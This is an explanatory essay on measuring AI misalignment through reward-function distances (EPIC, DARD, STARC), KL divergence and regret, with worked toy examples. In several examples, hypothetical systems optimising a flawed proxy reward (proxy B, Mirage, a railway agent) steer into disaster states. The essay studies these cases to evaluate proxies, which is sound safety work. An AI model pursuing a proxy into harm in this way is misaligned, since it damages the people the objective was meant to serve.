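# Measuring misalignment by objectives, by policies or by outcomes

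## Three places to measure misalignment: the objective, the policy and the outcome

An AI system is misaligned to the extent that it aims at, does or brings about something other than what the people concerned want. Researchers can measure that extent in three places. They can compare the objective the system pursues with the intended one, compare its choices with those of a reference (usually another system or a person), or run it and score the results.

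Two systems can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these measures is used. A language model whose behavior has barely changed from that of a well-behaved predecessor may do far more damage than one whose behavior has changed a great deal. A scoring function that matches people's wishes in almost every situation may still lead a system to the one situation where the two differ. Explaining why requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

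### Situations, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step a system finds itself in some situation (the technical word is "state"), takes an action, and lands in a new situation with a probability that depends on both. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the usual ingredients: a set of situations, a set of actions, the odds of starting in each situation, the transition probabilities, a reward function that assigns a number to every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. One complete run from start to end is a trajectory, and its return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards shrunk by powers of γ:

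$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, and a single reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 0.12. A policy's expected return is its average return over the randomness in its own choices and in the world. Regret is the return lost by following one policy instead of a better one. The comparison is with the best possible policy unless another is specified.

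All of this depends on which reward function is used. The true reward scores situations and actions as the people concerned would want them scored, but usually nobody can write it down, so developers train on a proxy reward instead. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers.

A language model is itself a policy: text comes in, and the model gives a probability to each possible continuation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish two ways of fitting it into the framework. In the older, preference-based kind of training, the prompt is the only situation. The model emits one answer, a score arrives and the run is over, so there is nothing to discount. In agentic training the model acts over many steps, sees only part of the state of the world, and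 can search, call a tool or change a file as well as write. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training such agents, lets a single action be a reply, a tool call or a mixture of both. (One can also cut finer and treat every token, the word-fragment a model emits at a time, as an action of its own.)

Zhang and colleagues treat plain text as an action that leaves the environment unchanged. This simplification is reasonable for training a search agent but much less suitable for measuring harm, because a good part of the harm a chatbot can cause happens when readers believe its text and act on it.

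### From objective to policy to outcome

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how the objective, the policy and the outcome are connected. The designer has a true reward over outcomes that is too complex to codify, so the agent gets a proxy, which contains only the information about the true reward that the designer conveyed. The agent learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Following that policy in the environment produces an outcome. In one example, a coding agent maintains a company's software. The proxy might be the number of unit tests passed, human ratings, or a combination of the two. The policy governs how the agent edits code and runs tests, and the outcome is the long record of requests, data and logs that follows.

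They also distinguish consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, from "deontological" ones, which score actions directly, as when a developer trains a model to imitate people. With an imitation objective, measuring misalignment in the objective is nearly the same as measuring it in the policy, because the objective is closeness to somebody's policy.

In this model the agent's policy is optimal for the proxy, but real training only finds a policy that scored well in the situations that came up during training. Richard Ngo's post *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts the possible failures by how the original reward function would score them. When a policy behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer misalignment if the policy earns high reward, because the reward function was wrong, and inner misalignment if it earns low reward, because the policy has learned some other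 goal. So "the objective" can mean either the reward used in training or the goal that the trained policy acts on, and a distance computed on the training reward is weak evidence about the learned goal.

Evan Hubinger's post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* describes how alignment at one level can imply alignment at the next. An objective function is outer aligned if every model that does perfectly on it is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if the best policy for the objective its behaviour reveals would do nothing that people judge to be bad. It is impact aligned if it actually does nothing that people judge to be bad. To get from outer alignment to intent alignment, the model's own objective must still match the training objective when situations change. To get from intent alignment to impact alignment, the model's competence must survive the change too. A reviewer of the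 post found this last step unclear, since an AI researcher with decent aims could unwittingly build a dangerous system and cause a catastrophe with no obvious failure of competence.

Information is lost between the objective and the policy, and again between the policy and the outcome, even when every step goes as designed. At the first step, many different rewards can produce the same policy. Gleave and colleagues imagine three situations, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is within reach, the system goes there, as the user would want. If A is closed off, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Watching the system in the original environment, for however long, would not reveal the difference. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards for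 which a given policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot determine the reward from it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much each kind of evidence leaves open. Some of the slack is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. But trajectories reveal a policy only in the situations it reaches, so an optimal policy's behaviour leaves the rewards elsewhere almost free. Their bleakest theorem concerns a change of environment. Suppose someone infers a reward from behaviour in training, and some actions have different consequences in deployment. For those actions the inferred reward can take any expected value whatever and still fit all the evidence. (The theorem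 needs rewards that depend on the situation an action leads to. It lapses for simpler ones.)

The step from policy to outcome is just as lossy, since many policies give one outcome. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies actions that lead to the same next situation. Moving probability from one of them to another changes the policy and nothing else. Language is full of this, because a model can make the same tool call after a hundred different preambles. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) does the accounting for KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities two distributions give, taken over samples from the first. If every text decodes to some action $a$, then for a policy $p$ and a reference policy $\rho$

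$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho) = \mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,\rho_A) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_A}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

The left side compares whole texts. The first term on the right compares the probabilities of actions, and the second compares the wordings of the same action. If reward and consequences depend only on the action, the wording term doesn't affect the return. A model's style can then drift a long way without harming anyone, but all of that drift counts towards its KL divergence.

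Gleave and colleagues consider the extreme case of a world that jumps to a random situation whatever the system does. All policies then earn the same return, so regret is zero however bad the objective. No distance between rewards can therefore set a lower limit on harm that holds in every environment, though some can set an upper limit.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object, such as a policy, is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. Identical rewards give the same best policies in any environment, and identical policies give the same expected outcomes in the same environment, but neither converse holds. This is the argument for measuring the objective, where a result could in principle cover situations nobody has met yet. An outcome measure captures what people care about, but only for the situations that came up. However, real systems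 are never identical to the reference, and a small difference in the objective can lead to a larger one in the policy or the outcome.

### Different from what?

Each of these numbers requires a reference to compare with. For an objective distance, the reference is the true reward, which is rarely available. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders learn a good stand-in once, from a large set of human data, and then compare other learned rewards with it. Because their distance obeys the triangle inequality, using a stand-in within ε of the true reward changes any measured distance by at most ε. For a policy distance, the reference is another policy, in practice often the same language model before further training. Developers choose this reference because it is available, and if it is a bad policy, a short distance from it does not show that the new policy is good.

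The reference point is easiest to overlook in outcome measures. Regret compares a system's return with the best achievable return, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this cannot distinguish a missed opportunity from a catastrophe. A system may fall far short of the optimum and still leave everyone better off than they were without it. The worst achievable return is also an awkward reference point, because reaching it takes a capable agent that is trying to do harm, and the usual worry is about one that is merely indifferent. Random action works as a reference point in the computer game Minecraft, where a player acting randomly changes almost nothing, but there could be environments where random action destroys everything.

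Their own proposal uses two fixed points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a very simple trajectory that has nothing to do with human preferences, roughly a world stripped of what past and continuing human effort has put into it. Performance $V$ is then η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

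$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

In the toy example, a grid on which human activity has already moved things close to the preferred spot, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit of that activity. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only at an η close to zero. Nobody can compute the orthogonal value of the actual world, so for now the definition is more useful in proofs than in tests. The baseline is more practical, and people often have "compared with not deploying it" in mind anyway.

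The result can also depend on whose wishes are used as the reference. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as the chance that two agents drawn at random from a population hold conflicting goals. For a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system, the score, weighted by importance to each agent, is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods.

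### Three actions, worked through

Take a single situation with three possible actions, good, mediocre and disaster, whose true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1000. The reference policy takes the good action nine times in ten and the disastrous one once in a million. Policies P and Q both depart from it:

| Policy | Good | Mediocre | Disaster | KL from reference (nats) | Expected true reward | Loss against reference |
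|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.099999 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.979 | 0 |
| P | 0.1 | 0.899999 | 0.000001 | 1.76 | 0.819 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | −0.021 | 1.0 |

P usually takes the mediocre action where the reference policy usually takes the good one. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.899999 × ln(0.899999/0.099999), which is −0.22 + 1.98, or about 1.76 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The disaster term is zero because P leaves the probability of disaster unchanged. Q is almost identical to the reference policy, except that it raises the probability of disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand. That adds 0.001 × ln(1000), or about 0.007 nats, and the slightly lower probability of the good action subtracts 0.001, for a total of about 0.006 nats.

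P is about 300 times as far from the reference as Q in KL divergence, but Q lowers expected reward six times as much. The measures differ because a thousandfold rise in an action's probability enters the KL divergence through its logarithm, about 6.9, but enters the expected loss in full. Policies with the same KL divergence can also have very different losses. A policy could have P's divergence of 1.76 nats solely from making disaster more likely. It would then give disaster a probability of about 16 per cent and lose about 159, compared with P's loss of 0.16.

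KL divergence ranks the two policies incorrectly here because the disaster is so large. If its reward were −1, Q would lose only 0.002, and KL divergence would rank them correctly. The reversal requires an action that is both rare under the reference policy and very harmful, which roughly describes the harms that safety researchers worry about most.

The choice of reference point also matters in this small world. Measured against the best policy, which always takes the good action, the regret is 0.021 for the reference policy, 0.181 for P and 1.021 for Q. If having no system is worth 0, P is useful and Q is very slightly harmful, but if having no system is worth 0.9, both are harmful.

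Now move upstream to the objective. Suppose a system perfectly optimises one of two proxy rewards. To compare each with the true reward, use the Pearson distance, the last step of Gleave and colleagues' method:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, computed over a weighted set of cases called the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 when the rewards rise and fall in exact proportion and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The full method first puts rewards into a standard form, but this makes no difference when there is only one step. The losses below are regrets relative to the best action.

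| Proxy | Good | Mediocre | Disaster | Optimiser picks | True reward lost | Distance, all three equally weighted | Distance, disaster left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | −1000 | mediocre | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | disaster | 1001 | 0.94 | 0 |

When the comparison includes all three actions, the distance ranks the proxies correctly. Proxy A puts good and mediocre in the wrong order, but this error is tiny compared with the disaster, which it scores correctly, so its correlation with the true reward is almost perfect. Proxy B scores the disaster wrongly and has a correlation of about −0.76. Without disaster in the comparison, A orders the two remaining actions backwards, so its distance is the largest possible, while B matches the true reward exactly. The distance then ranks B as the better proxy, even though optimizing B with all three actions available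 loses 1001 in true reward and optimizing A loses 0.2.

Even a careful evaluator can leave the disaster out. Suppose an evaluator weights the actions by how often the reference policy takes them. The exact distances are about 0.06 for A and 0.69 for B, still in the right order, because −1000 is large enough to affect them even at a weight of one in a million. But an evaluator who estimates the distances from ten thousand samples of the reference policy has a 99 per cent chance of never drawing the disaster, and will then report 1 for A and 0 for B.

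Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a railway version of proxy B in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. An agent controls two switches at a junction, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0, so it chooses the crash. The two value functions disagree on a quarter of the settings, while their Pearson distance, with the settings equally weighted, is 0.75, so even two objective distances can give quite different impressions of the same mistake. Cross and colleagues also prove that when people regard no state as perfect, tolerating any disagreement, even on a single state, allows for some agent whose optimisation ends in the worst state. This is an existence result, so it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such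 an agent.

### What a good measure would have to do

A useful measure has to predict harm, meaning that of two systems, the one with the worse score should do more damage. KL divergence fails this test in the example, and whether the Pearson distance passes depends on the coverage distribution.

A measure of misalignment also has to be computable on an actual language model. In the three-action world, a table gives the true reward. An evaluator of a language model has no such table, faces more possible answers than anyone could list, and may be looking for failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

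The measure also has to stay valid as models grow more capable. A system that optimizes proxy B but cannot carry out the third action takes the good one, so an evaluator would find zero regret when testing outcomes and perfect agreement with the best policy when comparing policies. Once the system can carry out the third action, the same proxy leads to a regret of 1001.

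## Distances between reward functions

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a system on it and watch what the system does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It can reject a good reward if the training algorithm cannot optimise it, and it can accept a bad one if the flaw makes no difference in the test environment. In their example of A, B and C, the system that ranks B and C in the wrong order would pass as long as A stayed available.

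Comparing the two rewards directly reveals the error even while A is available. If the people score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 and the system scores them at 2, 0 and 1, the system still chooses A, so its regret is zero. But the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.5. The comparison also requires no training run. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) adds that in driving or health care, running an experimental policy only to evaluate its reward may be too dangerous.

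### Why subtracting rewards fails

The obvious measure of distance between two reward functions, the average size of their difference over all transitions, fails even in a world with only two places. A transition is one step, made up of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. In this example, the places are home and goal, the agent can stay or move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

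| Move | R | R′ | −R | Canonical form of both R and R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Home to goal | 1 | 10 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Goal to home | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at goal | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

R gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the goal. R′ gives 10 for arriving, −10 for leaving and 0 for staying. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that walks to the goal and stays there has a return, counted from arrival, of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under R and also 10 under R′, all of it on arrival. Every other policy that starts from home also has the same return under both. Yet the root-mean-square difference between R and R′ is 6.7, while the difference between R and its opposite, −R, is only 1.4.

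Rescaling causes a similar problem. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand never changes which of two policies is better, but the result is far from the original. Dividing R and −R by a thousand brings them very close together, though they still rank any two policies in opposite order unless R ranks them equally.

R′ comes from R by potential shaping, which means adding the change in some "potential" Φ, a number attached to each situation:

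$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. In the example, Φ is 0 at home and 10 at the goal. The added terms cancel along a run because a step that ends in s′ adds γΦ(s′) and the next step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. In an endless run only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting point, and the policy doesn't affect where the run starts. Gleave and colleagues rely on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that any added term that isn't potential shaping changes the best policy for some reward in some environment.

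Developers shape rewards on purpose, for instance by rewarding a robot for each centimetre it moves towards its target, because a system learns faster from frequent feedback. So two good reward functions for the same task may well look as different as R and R′.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping and then ignores the scale. The first step rewrites each reward in a canonical form:

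$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

A is a random action, and S and S′ are random situations, all drawn independently. The term E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for a step out of s. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and this average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term with s′ likewise cancels changes in the potential of s′, and the last term removes a constant.

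In the two-place world with uniform draws, the average reward under R′ is 5 for a step out of home, −5 for a step out of the goal and 0 overall. The reward for moving from home to goal becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Under R, all three averages are 0.5, and the reward for the same move becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The results also match for the other moves, as the last column of the table shows.

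The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions. This distance is 0 for R and R′, whereas it would have been 0.38 without the canonical form. It is 1 for R and −R. For two uncorrelated rewards it is about 0.71, so two rewards with a published EPIC distance of 0.6 are close to unrelated.

The averages in the canonical form cover every pair of situations, including pairs that no single step could connect. Gleave and colleagues include these pairs because a step that is impossible in training may become possible later. They illustrate the benefit with two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards lead the agent along the same route. The rollout method then measures no difference between them, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards leads it to take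 a detour.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Let π_A be a best policy for reward R_A and π_B a best policy for R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from following π_B when R_A is the true reward has an upper limit:

$$G_{A}(\pi_A) - G_{A}(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

G_A is expected return under R_A, and the norm ‖R_A‖₂ measures the reward's overall size. The coverage constant K is large enough that, at any time step, each policy makes any given transition with at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If either policy can make a transition that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no K satisfies this condition and the guarantee does not apply. Otherwise the theorem gives a guarantee even for untested environments, which rollouts cannot do.

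The guarantee is also very loose. With 32 situations and 4 actions, there are 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 transitions. If all transitions have equal weight, a policy that is certain to make one particular transition at some step raises K to 4,096. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound then multiplies the distance by 16 × 4,096 / 0.05, or about 1.3 million, times the norm.

Suppose every reward is either +1 or −1, so that its root-mean-square size is 1. Every policy then earns between −20 and 20, so regret cannot exceed 40. At an EPIC distance of 0.1, the theorem's upper bound on regret is 131,000. The bound falls below 40 only at distances under 0.00003, which require a correlation of about 0.999999998 or higher. Even if K were 1, its lowest possible value, the distance would have to be under 0.125.

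An evaluator can lower K by putting more weight on the places where the two best policies go, but a direct comparison was meant to avoid having to find those policies. A narrow coverage distribution can also miss the places where the rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

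| Reward used in training | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, random and expert mixed | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial method, rewards on situations only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

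When the distances are computed on transitions from random behaviour, Mirage looks like the best of the imperfect rewards, but the policy trained on it is one of the two worst in the experiment. Mixing in an expert's behaviour takes the agent round the wall often enough to reveal the problem with Mirage. For the other rewards, the distances separate good from bad whichever coverage Gleave and colleagues used, even when the trained policies faced a wall in a different position. But Mirage is the case that matters for safety, because it is the same kind of proxy as proxy B in the three-action world. In that world, if the coverage comes from the reference policy, K is a million and the theorem's upper bound on the loss is about 15 million, while the actual loss is 1,001.

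### DARD: staying close to what can happen

EPIC's use of impossible transitions causes trouble when the reward is a neural network. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No such step was in the training data, so the network's score for it is arbitrary, and EPIC averages over many such scores. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next situations from a model of the environment instead:

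$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a situation that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The second step, the Pearson distance, is unchanged.

In one test by Wulfe and colleagues, an agent crosses an arena full of bouncing balls. They took a shaped version of the true reward, which has an EPIC distance of 0 from the original, and replaced it with random noise on physically impossible transitions only. This changed no reward that an agent could receive, but the EPIC distance rose to 0.64, while the DARD distance stayed at 0. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, the EPIC distance from the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned from reward labels (0.182), although the policies trained on them earned 33 and 82 respectively. The DARD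 distances, 0.064 and 0.050, ranked the two rewards correctly.

DARD needs a good model of the environment, and the environment must not change much after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works badly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves a few millimetres per step, because noise in the learned reward then obscures the real differences.

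The last term of the formula is also slightly off. It pairs something that follows s with something that follows s′, and those two need not be one step apart. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this to construct an awkward case. Three situations form a loop, and the agent moves to the next one whatever it does. One reward pays for the first action and the other for the second, but only on transitions that cannot occur. On all the others both pay nothing. Every policy earns zero under either reward, so they are the same for every practical purpose. With equal weight on all 18 conceivable transitions and γ at 0.9, the EPIC distance is 0.87 and the DARD distance is almost exactly 1. (In fairness to DARD, an evaluator who collects transitions by running the environment would never see the ones that differ.)

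### STARC: fixing the environment

Skalse and colleagues ask when two rewards put all policies in the same order in one given environment. Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the order, and so does a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an action without altering the average. For example, a lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in a hundred is worth the same, on average, as a payment of 1. EPIC has to treat the two as different because the odds could change in another environment. Skalse and colleagues argue that a distance should ignore the difference when the odds are fixed.

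Their distances (STARC is short for Standardised Reward Comparison) all have the form

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The function c canonicalises, n measures size so that dividing by it removes the scale, and m measures how far apart the results are. (A reward whose canonical form is zero everywhere stays at zero.) For n and m the ordinary Euclidean length and distance will do. For c, the most practical choice is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

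$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

The transition function τ gives the probability of each next situation, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. VAL therefore computes how much an agent gains or loses by taking action a once in situation s and otherwise following π. If two reward functions have the same VAL values for every situation and action, they rank all policies the same way.

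Geometry helps explain why this works. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it makes each transition, with later steps discounted. Its expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of that frequency times the transition's reward. A reward therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and optimising it means going as far as possible in that direction. Some components of a reward, such as shaping, don't change how policies compare with each other. The canonical form removes these components, and a STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards' remaining directions.

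Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance. It is *sound* if some constant U exists such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

A distance d between reward functions is *sound* if, for some positive constant U, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) is at most U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂), where J₁ is expected return under R₁. A small distance then limits the harm from optimising R₂ in place of R₁, even when optimisation stops well short of the best policy, which Gleave and colleagues' theorem does not cover. A distance is *complete* if, for some positive constant L, there are always two policies that R₂ ranks this way and whose loss under R₁ is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then means that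 serious harm is possible. All STARC distances are sound and complete, and any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors. The theorems do not guarantee that U is small or L large in environments of practical interest, and distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank particular rewards differently.

EPIC is neither complete nor sound. It is not complete because some rewards put all policies in the same order in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. The proof that it is not sound depends on what regret is measured against. In an example using the earlier loop of three situations, the true reward gives 1 for the first action and the learned reward gives 1 for the second, on the transitions that happen. Both give 1,000 for the first action on transitions that never happen. The EPIC distance is only 0.0006, because the two rewards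 are identical on the irrelevant transitions, where their values are huge. But the best policy for the learned reward is the worst one for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds, but because its norm includes the irrelevant rewards, it allows a loss of 1,000 or more when the returns of the best and worst policies differ by only 10. Skalse and colleagues compare the loss with the range of returns that policies can achieve, which seems the right comparison for anyone worried about harm.

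Completeness is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' remark that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in every environment, because each STARC distance is defined for a single environment. Their example was a world that jumps to a random situation whatever the agent does. In that world, if rewards depend only on where the agent ends up, every canonical form is zero, so the STARC distances are zero, as is the regret.

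A STARC distance computed in one environment may not carry over to another. If an outcome is unreachable in the first environment, the distance gives no information about how the two rewards score that outcome. Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator can use the transition function of the environment where the system will operate, and they don't regard the dependence as a meaningful limitation. Their reply is fair for a factory robot, but less convincing for a system whose deployment will involve situations and actions that nobody has listed.

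### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures, built from different choices of c, n and m, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 situations, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They measured the regret of optimal policies. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. VAL with Euclidean length and distance reached 0.856, and replacing both with sums of absolute values raised it to 0.873. EPIC explains about 61 per cent of the variance in regret, and this last variant explains about 76 per cent.

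EPIC predicts regret far better than its loose theorem suggests, and STARC does moderately better still. The choice of norm matters a lot, since EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 with regret when combined with norms that depend only on the largest entry. These results are also averages over random rewards, and a proxy under optimisation pressure is far from random.

In larger environments, an evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with the simulated robot arm. Their distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, was estimated at 0.90. A reward with a second, lesser target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the exact opposite 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, so the method could still pick the best of several candidates.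 But a reward estimated at 0.90 could be equivalent to the true one, so using such estimates in the soundness theorem would not give a usable limit on harm.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address samples that contain few of the possible transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD both need averages over transitions that the data may not contain. Nyanhongo and colleagues' distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form so that missing transitions distort it less, and in their tests it was better at recognising which rewards came from the same agent. They chose not to build on STARC because estimating V^π requires repeated passes over the environment and can take about as much computation as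 training a policy. This objection is partly fair, but π never changes, so each reward needs only one value estimate.

### Recent uses

Since 2024, researchers have used these distances both in theory and as a routine measure in experiments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC to work out how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the inference relies on slightly wrong assumptions. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses EPIC to evaluate rewards that a vision-language model computes from camera images. The paper's fine-tuning method lowered the distance to the simulator's true reward from 0.43 to 0.28 in a pole-balancing task, and from 0.34 to 0.31 for a robot arm reaching for a target. The paper leaves out a humanoid task used in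 earlier work because that task has no well-defined true reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. It covers methods where a language model writes a reward as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the outcome. On ten robot-arm tasks, the model-written rewards had EPIC distances of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, against 0.65 for random rewards. Revision generally brought them no closer, since over 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Distance also had almost no relation to how well the trained robots did, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of locomotion and reaching tasks.

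This limits what an evaluator can expect from EPIC when all the candidate rewards are reasonable, but it does not refute the earlier experiments, which compared rewards across a much wider range of quality. The result probably has several causes. The transitions came from a competent policy, so they may have missed the early stages of learning, when a policy needs guidance. Success on the arm tasks also differs from a high score on the benchmark's reward. Perhaps most important, EPIC ignores potential shaping by design, and shaping is a large part of what makes one reward easier to learn from than another. The theorems concern optimal policies, which a robot does not reach on a limited training budget.

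### Language-model reward models

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC among the tools for evaluating the reward models that developers use to train language models. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to have come closest to doing this in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, where they scored language models as judges of progress in five text environments, including household chores, a web shop and block-stacking puzzles. With one open-weight model as the judge, the average distance from the true reward was 0.32. Their own method, which has the model list objects and their attributes before comparing them with the goal, got 0.30. A critic trained on other data scored 0.74, slightly worse than a reward with no correlation to the true one would score.

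Shen and colleagues call this number EPIC distance, but they skip the canonical form and take the Pearson distance directly, which is valid when rewards depend on the situation alone. They also compute it within each run and then average, so a judge is not penalized for scoring one task generously and another harshly. They construct the true reward to rise step by step from 0 to 1 on an expert's run and to stay at zero on a random run, so a judge can match it closely and still measure poorly what people want.

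For a reward model that scores whole answers, the environment's dynamics are not an obstacle. The run ends after one answer, so nothing follows to be modelled, and both DARD and VAL reduce to

$$c(R)(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,R(x,y')$$

That is the score of answer y to prompt x, minus the average score of answers to the same prompt (for DARD, with its random answers also drawn from π). The subtraction is needed because developers train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt arbitrary. Suppose one model scores two answers to each of two prompts at 1 and 2, while another scores them at 11 and 12 for the first prompt and at 1 and 2 for the second. The models agree on everything that affects the choice of answer, but the plain Pearson distance between them is 0.67. After the subtraction, it is 0.

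The environment's dynamics matter again when the model acts as an agent. VAL then requires an estimate of how a run will go from each situation, but the environment includes websites, colleagues and users, whose responses no one can sample at will.

Coverage is a problem in either case. Nobody can give useful weight to every possible answer, so in practice the answers come from an existing model. If that model produces a certain answer once in a billion tries, and a policy trained on the reward model produces it every time, then K is a billion. An evaluator could add answers from a policy that has trained hard against the reward model, which is the language-model version of mixing in the expert's route through the maze. But this brings back some of the training, and it covers only the exploits that this policy has found.

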